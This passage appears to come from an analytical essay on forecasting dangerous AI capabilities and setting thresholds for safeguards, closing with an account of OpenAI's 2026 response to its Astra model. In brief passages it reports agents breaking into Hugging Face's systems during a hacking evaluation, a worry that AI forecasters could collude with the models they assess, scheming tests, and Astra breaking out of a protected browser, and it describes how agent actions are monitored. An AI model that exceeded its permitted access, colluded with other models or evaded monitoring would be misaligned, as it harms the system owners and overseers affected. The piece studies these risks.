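This comparison favours METR's method because the simulated models' success rates follow exactly the kind of curve that the method fits. Bova also gave every curve the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably, and he didn't model testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability. The case for recording each task's difficulty remains strong, but real evaluators should expect longer delays than those in the simulation.

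Delays in noticing and preparing add up. If testers notice five months late that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the safeguards take six months to build, a company that waits for the result will be unprotected for eleven months. Forecasts can also shorten the delay in noticing, by helping testers choose which harder tests to build. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it. They also suggest recording in advance what results to expect from new tests if current estimates are right and if they are too low.

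### Can evaluations support a forecast at all?

Some researchers doubt that results from today's models justify any confidence about future ones. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine the common plan of watching for precursors, which are simpler abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. The plan assumes that a model can't gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, that testers will detect the precursor, and that it will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability during training. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't currently justify these assumptions, and want regulators to stop development when the justification is inadequate.

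Suppose a developer tests its models after each doubling of training compute. It expects models to become able to exploit known software flaws before they can find unknown ones, so it plans to stop when a model can exploit known flaws. If the two abilities appear less than one doubling apart, a model may have neither at one test and both at the next. A better training method could also produce both at once.

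In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the same researchers argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities either. In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several.

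Later results support them on upper limits, since larger token budgets and different harnesses have often raised the same model's score considerably. But a company that follows the decision rule needs a probability, not a guaranteed limit. Suppose it starts by estimating a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and its testers would find that ability 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%, below the 10% cut-off. If less thorough testing would find the ability only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%, and the company should still prepare.

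Forecasters have a mixed record, and it is weakest on the subjects that matter most for safety. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no track records existed. Since then, respondents to AI Digest's survey have predicted some benchmark scores fairly well about a year ahead, as have Pimpale and colleagues using fitted curves. However, the survey's largest error was on hacking, and the biorisk experts missed the virology result by years.

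The evidence for using precursors is even weaker. Results from Apollo Research's early tests for scheming poorly predicted results from its later ones. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast (2026)* reports better results in small language models, for an ability whose internal precursor the researchers already knew. Across 80 training runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the precursor appeared, so a precursor at step 10,000 implied the ability at around step 11,900. The paper's warning system gave no false alarms in 33 cases designed to provoke them, though a simpler version failed all ten cases of one kind.

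The researchers say they haven't shown that this works for frontier models, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for most dangerous abilities. The warning also came only about 15% of the training run in advance, which would be about two weeks in a three-month run. That is long enough to pause training but far too short to build safeguards that take six months.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is a good reason to distrust a reassuring forecast but a much weaker reason to ignore an alarming one, and they warn against waiting for a test to reveal a problem. The seven assumptions they list for forecasts would be a useful addition to any developer's estimate of when it will cross a threshold, because each identifies something that could make the crossing come sooner.

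### Developers may shade their own estimates

A developer has a reason to report a low probability if a high one would bring delays or extra duties. Abaluck argues that AI companies have too little incentive to reduce the worst risks, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

A developer that bears only part of the harm can make the wrong decision for society even if its forecast is honest. Suppose preparing safeguards costs the company 1, and crossing the threshold without them would cause losses of 2 for the company and 8 for everyone else. Preparing is worthwhile for society if the probability of crossing is above 10%, but for the company only if it is above 50%. A company that believes the probability is 30% will therefore wait. If a regulator requires preparation above 10%, the company gains by reporting 8%.

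Scoring the forecasts helps only a little here, because a worse Brier score matters little compared with an expensive delay. Bova and colleagues describe a related problem with test results. Under a tight deadline, staff may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal.

The regulator can avoid much of this by setting the cut-off itself and comparing the company's estimate with forecasts from people with no stake in the release. Outsiders know less, so a lower estimate from the company isn't proof of dishonesty, but the company should have to explain the difference. Abaluck's AI forecasters would have the inside information without the company's incentives. He acknowledges that companies might hide information from them and proposes audits and heavy penalties, including criminal liability. He also worries that the AI forecasters might collude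 with the models they assess, so he would use several from different sources. In his analysis, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, so human forecasters would still have to check them.

### A predictable score may say little about harm

The decision rule uses the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and a benchmark score is only evidence of that capability. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance that its next model will reach a certain score on a biology test. It thinks a model that reaches the score has a 10% chance of giving attackers serious help, and a model that doesn't has a 2% chance. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 6.8%. Even if the company were certain that the model would reach the score, the probability would only rise to 10%. The company would learn more about the risk by studying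 how well the score predicts serious help to attackers than by improving its forecast of the score.

The biology results show how large this gap can be. OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on a written test, but novices in Active Site's laboratory trial got no significant benefit from language models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also argues that, for attack and defence in general, the effect of a new capability depends on practical obstacles as well as on what the model can do.

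A forecast can also lead a company to prepare too little. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model would have to be able to pass that test to cause harm. If it could cause harm by a route the testers hadn't considered, the company might correctly forecast a low score and still be unprepared.

A company can reduce the problem by forecasting several kinds of evidence, including studies with people and attacks on realistic systems, and by stating in advance how much each result would change its estimate of the danger. Forecasts of scores still help it decide when to pay for those more expensive studies.

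### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision in August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

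On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. **OpenAI based this announcement on tests it had already run, not on a forecast.** It cited internal evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments, and said it had reached its conclusion the night before. Because the tests were preliminary, OpenAI acted before confirming the result, but it already had the model and evidence of the model's capabilities.

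OpenAI set these limits on its work with Astra:

- It paused internal activities that didn't meet its new security requirements.
- It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
- It monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, for risky actions.

OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on further tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown in development until the right safeguards were in place, and OpenAI did not announce a complete halt.

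These measures were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Not all of this was due to Astra's results. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after an incident that didn't involve Astra, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation.

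On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While taking it, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

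The later tests supported the decision to act early, although OpenAI ran them and judged the results itself. We can't tell from one confirmed suspicion whether the company acts at the right probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 60%, and a company with a 10% cut-off would act at 60% but not at 2%. If OpenAI had published a probability on 7 August, outsiders could have scored its accuracy 25 days later.

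OpenAI could strengthen its protections within weeks partly because it had been building safeguards for High models since at least February and was already tightening security after the Hugging Face incident. To be ready by 7 August, a developer that needed six months to prepare would have had to start in early February, when its only grounds for starting would have been a forecast.
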